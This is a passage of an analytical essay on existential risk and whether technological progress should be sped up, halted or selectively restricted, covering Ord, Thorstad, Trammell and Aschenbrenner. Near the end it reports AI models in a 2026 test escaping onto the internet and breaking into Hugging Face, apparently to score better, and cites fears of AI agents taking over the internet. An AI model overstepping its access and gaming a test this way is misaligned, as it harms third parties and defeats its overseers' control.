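If the date of extinction is fixed, advancing progress by a year removes the year at level 1 and adds one at level 11. If extinction comes whenever a certain technology is reached, the year at level 1 is still lost, but no year is added. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. A permanent increase in speed would do more damage. If progress towards the same fatal technology were twice as fast, each level would last half as long, halving the total to 27.5.

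Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually assume that progress continues forever, so there is always another, better year to bring forward. Many models also give future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the original path in the example is worth about 40.8 and the advanced path about 41.9, even though the advanced path contains less welfare. This justification for faster progress relies on impatience, and Ord finds it troubling that the last generation would bear the loss.

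Since nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, the size of the possible gain matters too. Ord calculates that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, advancing progress is worthwhile if there is at least a 10% chance that the date of extinction is fixed. In general, if the final years are k times as good, the chance has to be at least 1/k. He considers this a promising defence of progress. It is much less useful to someone who doubts that progress improves life, because if the final years are only 1.25 times as good as the present, the chance of a fixed date has to be at least 80%.

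Many real dangers fit neither column of the table. Ord suggests dividing the hazard rate into a part that depends on the date and a part that depends on progress. He also mentions state risks, where advancing by a year means spending one year less in a dangerous condition. People then lose a year at the present level but avoid that year's risk. If the risk is 0.1% a year and the future beyond it is worth 1,000 years like the present, the loss and the gain are equal. If the future is worth more than that, advancing faster is better.

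The result also depends on whose welfare counts. If advancing progress by a year also brings extinction a year earlier, humanity loses one year like the present. Losing that year is an improvement if farmed animals suffer so much that its total welfare is negative. People now alive may benefit from faster progress even if humanity's total welfare falls. In the example, someone who lives through only the first five years gets 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 units instead of 15, whatever happens later.

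### Delay and a permanent stop

If a technology will end humanity, delaying it by a year is worthwhile, but adds only one more year at the present level of welfare. Stopping it permanently might prevent extinction altogether, but would give up all later improvement. In the example, stopping at level 1 is better than the original total of 55 only if humanity then lasts more than 55 years. If welfare would otherwise have climbed to 100 before the end, the original total would be 5,050, and humanity would have to last more than 5,050 years at level 1 to exceed it. If the date of extinction is fixed, stopping reduces the total from 55 to 10.

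Delaying technology and stopping it permanently therefore need different support. Justifying a delay requires showing that technology probably determines when extinction happens, and that the year gained is worth more than the risk of postponing improvements if the date is fixed. Justifying a permanent stop also requires showing that stopping would remove the danger and that people could maintain the stop for long enough without another disaster striking first.

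If people knew that the last step was the fatal one, they would do much better by stopping at level 9 than at level 1. The first nine years are worth 45 units and every later year adds 9, so their total would pass 55 within two more years. Much of the case for stopping early therefore depends on not knowing which step is fatal, and research that identified it would weaken the case.

Ord argues for neither a delay nor a stop. He says he is not claiming that advancing progress is bad, and he does not try to judge which kind of ending is more likely. He points out that humanity's fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century. So if humanity dies out within the next few thousand years, people will probably have caused it, but this does not show whether it will die out that soon. He describes himself as an optimist and an advocate of progress who found a gap in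 the usual argument for it and hopes somebody can close it.

### Why a lasting high risk weakens the case for reducing it

Supporters of targeted restriction often emphasize that the risk of extinction is high, since people normally have more reason to prevent a likely disaster than an unlikely one. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that this reasoning fails if the risk stays high. His 2022 paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, published in 2023 as *High risk, low reward*, uses a model that Ord developed.

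In the simplest version of the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. An action removes a fraction f of this century's risk, reducing it from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. Let A be the expected value of surviving this century. Survivors have the century itself, worth v, and a chance of 1 − r of surviving the next one, which would put them in the same position again. So

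A = v + (1 − r)A, which gives A = v/r.

The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Its value is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk of extinction for one century is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% a century, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and the future at stake is worth five centuries. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but the future at stake is worth fifty centuries. The gain in both cases is worth half a century. Reducing the risk by one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%.

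These values are modest only by the standards of Thorstad's opponents, who think reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, relieving poverty. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth ten years of life for everyone on Earth, far more than almost any ordinary policy achieves. But removing a trillionth of it would be worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad says lifting several people out of poverty may be better than that.

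If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, the future that extinction would destroy, F, is also worth at most about 400 years of present world welfare. In the illustrative example at the start, stopping everything was better than allowing everything only if F was above 400. So someone who expects a high risk to continue whatever people do has a weaker case for giving up the benefits of technology than someone who expects humanity to last.

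Someone who opposes technological progress in general can reply that a halt would reduce the risk in every later century as well. If a permanent halt cut the risk from 20% to 0.1% a century, the expected future would grow from 4 centuries to 999, all at today's standard of living. That gain depends on the halt lasting. In Thorstad's model, even eliminating all risk for one century adds only one century to the expected future if the old risk then returns. The same limit applies to a targeted ban that governments later abandon.

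#### When risk falls later

Thorstad considers several ways to defend the pessimist's position. If each century is worth a fixed amount more than the one before, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 0.5 centuries like the present when the risk is 20%, and 50 when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5 and nearly 50,000. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but far more so on the optimist's estimate of risk than on the pessimist's.

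The most promising way to defend the value of reducing extinction risk is to assume a time of perils, a dangerous period after which the risk falls. *High risk, low reward* assumes a risk of 20% a century during this period, and its table gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
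|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, the same action would be worth 0.1 centuries. Restricting a few technologies now would therefore bring very large gains only if the danger passed quickly and the later risk were very low, or if the value of each century rose steeply.

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall. Pessimists think that powerful new technology created the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some of them expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds their accounts vague. He says that even if all countries acted as one, they would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5% of the world's people has now. Greater wealth could pay for more safety, but each country would prefer to leave the expense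 to others. Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from these at only 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, compared with one in six for all existential risks.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by helping people manage other threats. This is a large omission because Ord attributes most of the present risk to AI, and many of the people he is answering expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer.

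#### Replies to Thorstad

The most direct reply is that risk will probably fall. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the EA Forum version of the paper, expects cheap detection and sterilization to stop engineered diseases, and stable institutions to enforce weapons bans for an extremely long time. The commenter puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%. That figure is a guess, because none of these defences exists yet on the scale required. But Thorstad's conclusion requires great confidence that no such defences will ever work.

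*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) argues that even a 1% chance of an extremely valuable future is enough to make reducing the risk of extinction very valuable. When a model gives a tiny probability, the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger. If there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century, the 10% reduction is worth about 160 centuries by Thorstad's formula, even if the danger never falls in the other 99% of cases.

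In the forum discussion, Thorstad accepts that a one-in-a-million chance of a sufficiently safe future would often be enough. But he replies that it would be unusual for risk to rise, fall almost to nothing and stay there forever, and that without a positive argument for this pattern, its probability might be below one in a million. He adds that the danger might return. If it rose to 20% once every ten centuries and were zero in between, the future after the present danger would be worth only about 50 centuries, and the 10% reduction would be worth less than one century. He is right that a temporary fall is not enough, but a probability below one in a million seems too confident, given how little anyone knows about the technology and institutions of the distant future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead for a similar view, that it would be overconfident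 to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years.

Another commenter argues that survival is evidence of safety. If humanity is still here after 79 centuries, it has probably not been facing a 10% risk in each of them and getting lucky. This is correct, and it makes the expected future much longer, but it does not by itself raise the value of reducing risk proportionally. If the risk is equally likely to be 39.9% or 0.1% in every century, the expected future is worth about 500 centuries instead of 4, but removing a tenth of the risk is still worth a tenth of a century, because the formula gives fv in both cases. Nearly all of the expected future is in the safe world, where there is almost no risk to remove, and nearly all of the risk is in the dangerous world, where there is almost no future to save. Someone else in the discussion also noticed this mistake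 and called it "borrowing" the risk from one world and the valuable future from the other.

A high risk does not always weaken the case for reducing it. One commenter showed that if the dangerous period is short, the same proportional reduction is worth more when the risk is higher, provided that the risk per century is below one divided by the number of dangerous centuries. With two dangerous centuries and a very safe future after them, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth nearly 80% more at a risk of 20% than at 10%. Thorstad's claim that pessimism undermines the case for reducing risk therefore applies to pessimism about the long run, but can fail for people who are pessimistic only about this century.

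*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that humanity might achieve immense value before going extinct, even if extinction is inevitable. If every century after this one were worth 1,000 times as much as the present one, and the risk stayed at 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 80 present centuries. This reply works even if the risk never falls, but it requires a very large improvement soon. A participant in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* explains that Thorstad has also argued that people have fewer children as they grow richer, so future populations may be much smaller than enthusiasts for space settlement assume. The hope of a short but very valuable future is also a reason to advance the technologies that would produce it, so it gives little support to opposing progress.

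### Resignation to collapse

Thorstad compares two people. One faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend but can expect a long, happy life after that, while the other faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they have more reason to make their remaining days good. Some writers think humanity is already in the second person's position.

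The best known is Jem Bendell, who was a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria when he published *Deep Adaptation* in 2018. Reviewers for an academic journal had asked for major changes, so he released the paper through his university. He concluded that climate change made social collapse inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible. Hundreds of thousands of people downloaded the paper, and it influenced some early members of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion.

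Climate scientists were much less impressed. Michael Mann dismissed the paper as pseudo-science, and Myles Allen of Oxford thought it far-fetched to predict collapse within a few years. In a detailed criticism published in 2020, Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt agreed that climate change was extremely dangerous, but objected that Bendell had relied on outlying claims about melting Arctic ice and sudden releases of methane from the seabed. Some of the ice forecasts he took seriously had already failed, and the Arctic still had summer ice in 2025. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very unlikely that frozen methane deposits under the sea would noticeably increase emissions this century.

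The inference from a hotter climate to worldwide collapse is even weaker. Failed harvests could bring down governments, but predicting this for nearly every country requires evidence about trade, food stocks and politics, of which Bendell offered little. In a revised edition in 2020, he presented inevitable collapse as his belief rather than as fact. In his 2023 book, *Breaking Together*, he argues that the collapse of industrial societies has already begun. This claim is harder to test than a prediction of collapse by a certain date, because almost any bad news could count as evidence for it.

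Bendell advises people to prepare. He asks what they most want to keep, what they should give up to avoid making matters worse, and what older practices they could bring back. People might move away from vulnerable coasts, shut down industrial plants that would be dangerous if nobody maintained them, eat food in season and depend more on their neighbours. He later added the need for people to reconcile with one another and with the prospect of death. Much of this would be sensible even if the chance of collapse were small.

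This is a criticism of industrial growth and of faith in technical solutions, not of technology in general. If collapse is inevitable, stopping invention cannot prevent it, and the remaining question is which technologies would make life better before and after it. Drought-resistant crops, solar panels that villagers can repair and vaccines that need no refrigeration would be more useful in a collapsing society than in a stable one.

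In late 2016 the ecologist Guy McPherson predicted that humans would be extinct within ten years, a period that is almost over. He also argued that shutting down industry would kill people sooner, because pollution particles reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. The particles do have this effect, but the best estimate of the offset is around half a degree, far too little to cause extinction. But on his own assumptions, opposing industry would hasten extinction. He advised people to pursue excellence and love in the time they had left.

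Some people who oppose technology are also resigned to collapse. Kingsnorth, whose recent book attacks the Machine, co-founded the Dark Mountain Project in 2009 for writers who had stopped believing that anyone could save industrial civilization. In a 2013 essay he recommended withdrawing from campaigns, protecting wild places, doing practical work and building refuges for whatever is worth preserving. He gave up campaigning against the system because he expected it to collapse, but his objections to technology concern freedom, nature and the sacred, and he could keep them even if he came to expect civilization to last.

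Very pessimistic people need not give up, however. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to survive advanced AI and should aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant that people should keep doing whatever improved the odds, however poor they were. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. If F is 1,000, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth a year of present world welfare. Giving up makes sense only if nobody can change the odds, which is a much stronger claim than that the odds are bad.

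## Whether stopping technology would make humanity safer

People who oppose technological progress in general because they fear catastrophe usually assume that stopping it would lower the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* gives reasons to doubt this. If humanity already has technology that could destroy it, stopping may only prolong the danger.

### Time spent in danger

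In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity is in a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the stage lasts 100 years at the present pace of development, and the next stage is safe. The hazard rate summed over those 100 years is 0.1, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of survival. If development goes twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years, the sum is 0.05, and the chance of survival is about 95%. If people stop development during the stage, they face the same 0.1% every year forever, and their chance of survival falls towards zero.

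The hazard rate may also vary from one level of technology to the next. Each level then adds to X its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there:

X = ∫ (hazard rate at level A ÷ speed of development at level A) dA

Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level of technology, so it reduces X even if the next few levels are more dangerous than this one. People living through the acceleration would see the annual risk rise and might think their long-term prospects had got worse, although in this model they would have improved. If later levels never become safe enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed.

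Returning to an earlier level of technology helps only if people stay there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk was perhaps much lower then, but if people developed the same technology again, they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs a second time. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

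### Why risk might rise and then fall

This simple model gives no reason to expect later stages to be safe. The economic argument for expecting safety is that richer people will pay more for it. Pollution in many countries rose as industry grew, then fell once people were rich enough to value clean air above more goods. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality.

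Aschenbrenner's first draft modeled an economy in which one sector produced consumer goods, another produced safety, and researchers could work for either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that faster growth in this model raised the annual risk but reduced the number of years people faced it, because they became rich enough to put safety first sooner.

In the 2024 version, technology improves at a steady rate, and a planner acting for all of humanity decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner might ban risky products or pay for pandemic detection. Let A be the most that people could consume and x the share that they actually consume. With k as a constant,

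hazard rate = k × A^α × x^β

Here α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α at 1 and β at 2 in their simulation. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, A doubles and x halves, so the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. The hazard rate falls because β is greater than α. Otherwise people could not make themselves safer without becoming poorer, and they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

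The planner's choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the last. If γ is above 1, people eventually give up enough consumption for humanity to have a chance of lasting forever. If γ is exactly 1, catastrophe is certain because the hazard rate falls too slowly, only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

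Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. The happiness surveys fit a value of 1 better, since average happiness rises by about the same amount each time income doubles. Economists infer γ from how people save, work and take risks, and this behaviour may be a better guide than surveys to what people would pay for safety. Still, humanity's chance of lasting for ever depends on γ, and different kinds of evidence give values on different sides of the threshold.

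#### A halt in the simulation

In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The chance of permanently avoiding a man-made catastrophe is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so the benefit of moderately faster progress is small.

A permanent halt makes much more difference. The table compares continued development with a permanent halt today, using the same parameters. The halt would keep the hazard rate at its present value in the simulation, 0.108% a year.

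| Chance of survival | For 100 years | For 270 years | For 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development continues | 86% | 75% | 66% | 65% |
| Development stops today | 90% | 75% | 34% | 0 |

The halt is safer for about the first 270 years because people avoid the more dangerous decades around the peak. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their grandchildren could therefore accept the model and still see a halt as safer, though they would give up the benefits of progress. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* adds that stagnation might be better if the risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high.

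The decline after the peak also requires people to sacrifice an enormous share of their consumption. Two centuries later, people in the simulation consume only about 8% of what they could and give up the rest for safety. They are still more than four times as rich as at the peak, so the choice is not absurd, but no society has done anything like it in peacetime. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety measures with other purposes.

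The argument also applies to people who would keep technological growth permanently slow rather than stop it. With these parameters, humanity has a chance of lasting for ever only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. An economy that added the same amount to its capacity every year would grow far too slowly.

### Risk from new inventions

The comparison changes if it includes transition risk, the danger posed by the experiments that lead to new technology. Suppose ten future experiments each have a 1% chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they take ten years or a thousand. A permanent halt would avoid this risk. If today's world were perfectly safe, as the economist Charles Jones assumes in his model of AI, stopping would be the safest choice.

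Haste can also make the experiments more dangerous. If ten laboratories work at once instead of in turn, inspectors have less time for each, and nobody can learn from one accident before the next experiment begins. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making annual risk proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the annual risk but halves the number of years development takes, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk and doubles the total risk.

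We can combine the two kinds of risk in one formula. Let a be the state risk that humanity accumulates over a stretch of development at the present speed, and b the transition risk. If development goes s times as fast,

X = a/s + b × s^(ζ − 1)

A slightly slower pace is safer than the present one if (ζ − 1) × b is greater than a, meaning that slowing down prevents more danger from haste than it adds from waiting. The next table uses the dangerous stage from the earlier example, so a is 0.1, and assumes that b is 0.4 and ζ is 2.

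| Speed of development | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.05 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Present | 0.1 | 0.4 | 61% |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% |
| One-tenth | 1 | 0.04 | 35% |
| Permanent halt | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Half speed is the safest in this example. A halt removes all the transition risk, but people never leave the dangerous stage.

The December 2025 version focuses on which speed is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the danger of haste can limit the safest rate, but the rate stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". The 2024 version concluded that acceleration typically lowers risk or leaves it unchanged.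 The newer conclusion is easier to defend because it allows that the world may already be moving too fast.

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's first draft, a reader objected that the hazard rate would fall nearly to zero after a halt, since no new dangerous technologies would arrive. This matters a great deal for any finite period. If the risk after a halt were one in a million a year, and the inventions ahead carried a total risk of 20%, the halt would be safer for more than 200,000 years. But nuclear weapons and published methods for altering viruses would still exist. An opponent of technological progress who relies on this objection would also have to get rid of those, which is much harder than stopping research.

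Good policy can strengthen the case for speed. Testing waste water for new diseases, for example, guards against every dangerous biological experiment under way, so it does more good when many happen at once. When the planner is already giving up consumption for safety, the value of ζ above which acceleration increases total transition risk rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 at the simulation's values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this exaggerates the advantage of speed, because many precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory. They expect that in other plausible models acceleration would not reduce transition risk.

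### Protection that comes with time

Slowing down can also help if safety improves over time regardless of what happens to technology. Governments may learn from experience how to inspect laboratories, and hostile countries may slowly come to trust one another. In an example adapted from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate at time t is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the divisor represents steadily improving safety policy. If technology stays at 1, the total hazard over all time, X, is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, X is 2 and the chance is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

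If institutions kept getting better at preventing catastrophe for centuries after invention ended, a complete halt would be the safest option even in the long run. The case for opposing all technological progress depends on something like this being true. Some improvement is likely, but much of what makes dangerous technology safer is itself technology, such as vaccines and the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, and a halt would prevent new safeguards of this kind from being invented.

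Delay also gives people time to discover harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by using a technology more widely from learning by waiting. A side effect may appear only after several years, and if expansion is irreversible, a company that grew quickly cannot then scale back. They find that when regulators do not know what a company is learning, the best guaranteed result comes from capping how fast it may expand and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Unlike a permanent halt, such a cap allows expansion to continue when the evidence is good.

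Delaying a technology protects people only if they use the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and doing safety research. In this analysis, slowing down adds months of danger from the models already in use and does not change the danger of each advance. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if safety research makes later models safer.

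Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the company instead puts all its computing power into safety research first, then follows the original development schedule at most a year late while spare computing power still goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. This requires safety research to have some minimum productivity, which nobody has measured. The result supports a temporary delay used for safety research, but not a pause in which companies only continue serving customers.

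### Whether people would choose safety

According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. If so, a society could consume less without becoming much safer. He still thinks the rise-and-fall curve is the best argument for a time of perils. In the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he adds that the result depends on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly.

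In the 2024 model, technology now raises the hazard rate directly, even if policy stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets his criticism, but it does so only partly, because they still have to assume that β is greater than α, so that spending on safety can outpace the dangers of new technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that if β is smaller, civilization is doomed whether growth is fast or slow. That is a good reason to study the case where β is greater, but not evidence that it is.

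Another problem is that the model assumes a planner who acts for all of humanity, and no such planner exists. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in response to Aschenbrenner's draft that rivalry can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the decline in risk may never come if people fail to coordinate, or if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger. Real governments might wait for a warning that comes too late, instead of reducing risk in good time as the model's planner would.

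Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional standards. They say a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to make slower development safer. Rivalry between great powers has been severe and lasting for most of recorded history. But a general halt would require these rivals to cooperate more closely than safety policy does, so the objection about bad policy weakens the case for speed but adds little to the case for stopping.

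AI is the most important exception, because much of its danger is transition risk. People would avoid that risk if they never built systems they could not control, whereas the hazard from nuclear weapons would stay roughly the same. The simulation, in which risk rises and falls smoothly, is a poor guide to a danger that may arrive within a few years and could kill everyone before people become rich enough to care more about safety. But avoiding that danger requires halting only the development of AI that people could not control.

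### What a halt would leave unfinished

A halt would also preserve today's unsolved problems. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Countries could replace much of this with existing solar, wind and nuclear power, but they still lack cheap ways to make steel and cement or fly airliners without emissions. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* uses nuclear power to show that blocking a technology does not stop society from changing. Demand for energy kept growing, so delaying nuclear power meant burning more coal, even though opponents of nuclear power had not campaigned for that. Extreme warming is unlikely to kill everyone, but it could cause famine and war in a world that had stopped looking for new solutions.

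Food production needs continual invention just to keep harvests from falling. Fungi and insects evolve to attack resistant crops, so plant breeders have to keep developing new varieties. Bacteria also evolve resistance to antibiotics, and resistant infections already kill more than a million people a year.

Reversing technology would be much worse than stopping it. Roughly half the world's population depends on food grown with nitrogen fertilizer, which factories make mainly from natural gas. Someone who opposes technology in general and wants to dismantle industry has to explain how some four billion people would eat, or accept that most of them would die. Desperate governments might also fight over the remaining food while they still had nuclear weapons, which could cause the catastrophe that dismantling industry was meant to prevent.

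Natural disasters are a weaker argument against stopping, because they are so unlikely to cause human extinction. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues estimated an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year for this risk. Even at that rate, humanity would have about a 99.9% chance of surviving natural disasters for another thousand years without any new defence against asteroids or volcanoes. These dangers would matter only to a civilization that had already avoided destroying itself for a very long time.

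*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth over 45 years without causing anything like a catastrophe. Innovation continued in other industries. This is good evidence that a country can restrict one technology without disaster, but a general halt would stop innovation in those other industries too.

### Which opponents still have a case

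The model most undermines the case for freezing technology at its present level for the sake of humanity's distant future. A freeze would keep the weapons that already exist and give up the chance of making them less dangerous. Unless state risk keeps falling on its own afterward, a freeze makes catastrophe certain eventually.

Someone who expects the hazard rate never to fall has a different reason to stop technological progress. Humanity would not survive forever either way, but it could gain time by giving up all later progress. A constant risk of 1% a year gives it an expected hundred years, while a constant risk of 0.1% gives it a thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy when long-term survival is impossible.

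The mathematical argument also does not apply to the proposal to go back to life before industry and stay there. With no nuclear weapons or laboratories, only the small natural risk would remain. But every country would have to refuse to industrialize in every generation, even though the first country to industrialize would gain a huge military advantage. Most of the easily reached coal and oil would already be gone, which might slow a second industrial revolution without preventing it.

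## The case for restricting only the most dangerous technologies

If a general halt would keep existing weapons and prevent people from inventing protection against them, an obvious alternative is to stop only the inventions most likely to kill everyone. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Most technology has large baseline benefits.
2. A few kinds of technology could cause human extinction, which nobody could correct afterwards.
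3. People can still avoid that outcome.
4. People can pick out the dangerous kinds and restrict them without giving up most of the others.

People who oppose technological progress in general reject different parts of the case for restricting only the most dangerous technologies. Some doubt that progress improves life, so they deny that it has large benefits. Others think catastrophe is certain whatever people do. Kaczynski denied that anyone could separate the good parts of industrial society from the bad.

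The philosopher Émile Torres also comes close to general opposition. In passages that Brennan quotes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres writes that at the current rate of development a global catastrophe "is almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and that people should slow innovation or halt it completely. Brennan replies that child mortality has fallen, and that premature babies and people on ventilators need machines to stay alive. Solar power has also improved greatly since 2021, when Torres called for the halt.

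These are good reasons to value technology, but they do not answer Torres's main claim, because a near-certain catastrophe could easily kill more people than a halt would. A better answer is that people may be able to prevent the catastrophe by giving up much less. Brennan suggests that Torres may want only this, and credits Bostrom with the idea of avoiding unusually risky technologies.

### What would make a technology exceptional

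Supporters of targeted restriction usually have engineered pandemics and advanced AI in mind. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of their reasons in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because he thought all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, a virus keeps spreading with no further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, the 33rd round of infection alone would exceed eight billion cases. At five days a round, this would take less than six months. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or avoid one another, but they could still reach far more people than a single bomb.

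Joy also expected that a few people would be able to cause such harm. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. The record so far is less alarming. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. Making DNA has since become much cheaper, and AI can supply some of the missing expertise. It is still uncertain how much this helps an unskilled attacker in a real laboratory.

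A further reason to restrict technologies that could cause human extinction is that nobody would survive to correct the mistake. People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, for example, engineers traced the cause to metal fatigue and changed the design.

The last reason, loss of control, applies mainly to AI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take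 over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that they could lose control permanently. Even the damage Amodei describes would be far short of extinction.

The table applies these tests to four technologies.

| | Harm spreads by itself | A small group could cause it | Extinction seems possible | Developers could lose control |
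|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | Yes | Increasingly plausible | Yes | Yes, after release |
| Advanced AI | Yes, if it can copy itself | Not by building it, but perhaps by misusing it | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Disputed | Mainly through accidents and false alarms |
| Ordinary computer viruses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The possibility of extinction is the only feature a technology must have to qualify for restriction. The other features matter because they make extinction more likely or harder to prevent. Requiring all of them might exclude advanced AI, because training the strongest systems takes data centres that cost billions of dollars, while accepting any single feature would include ordinary computer viruses.

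Nuclear weapons belong among the technologies to restrict if a nuclear war could kill everyone, most likely by filling the upper atmosphere with soot and ruining harvests for years. Many supporters of targeted restriction accept this. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of experts signed in 2023, ranks extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. Because nuclear weapons already exist, the most useful restriction is to reduce stockpiles rather than stop research. Joy thought that cutting the world's arsenal to 100 weapons would remove the threat of extinction.

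### Changing the order of inventions

Even if people cannot prevent a dangerous invention for ever, they may be able to make sure a defence arrives first. This is the aim of differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks. In biology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying work on biological weapons.

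As an invented example, suppose that a weapon will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 20, and that each year in between carries a 1% risk of catastrophe.

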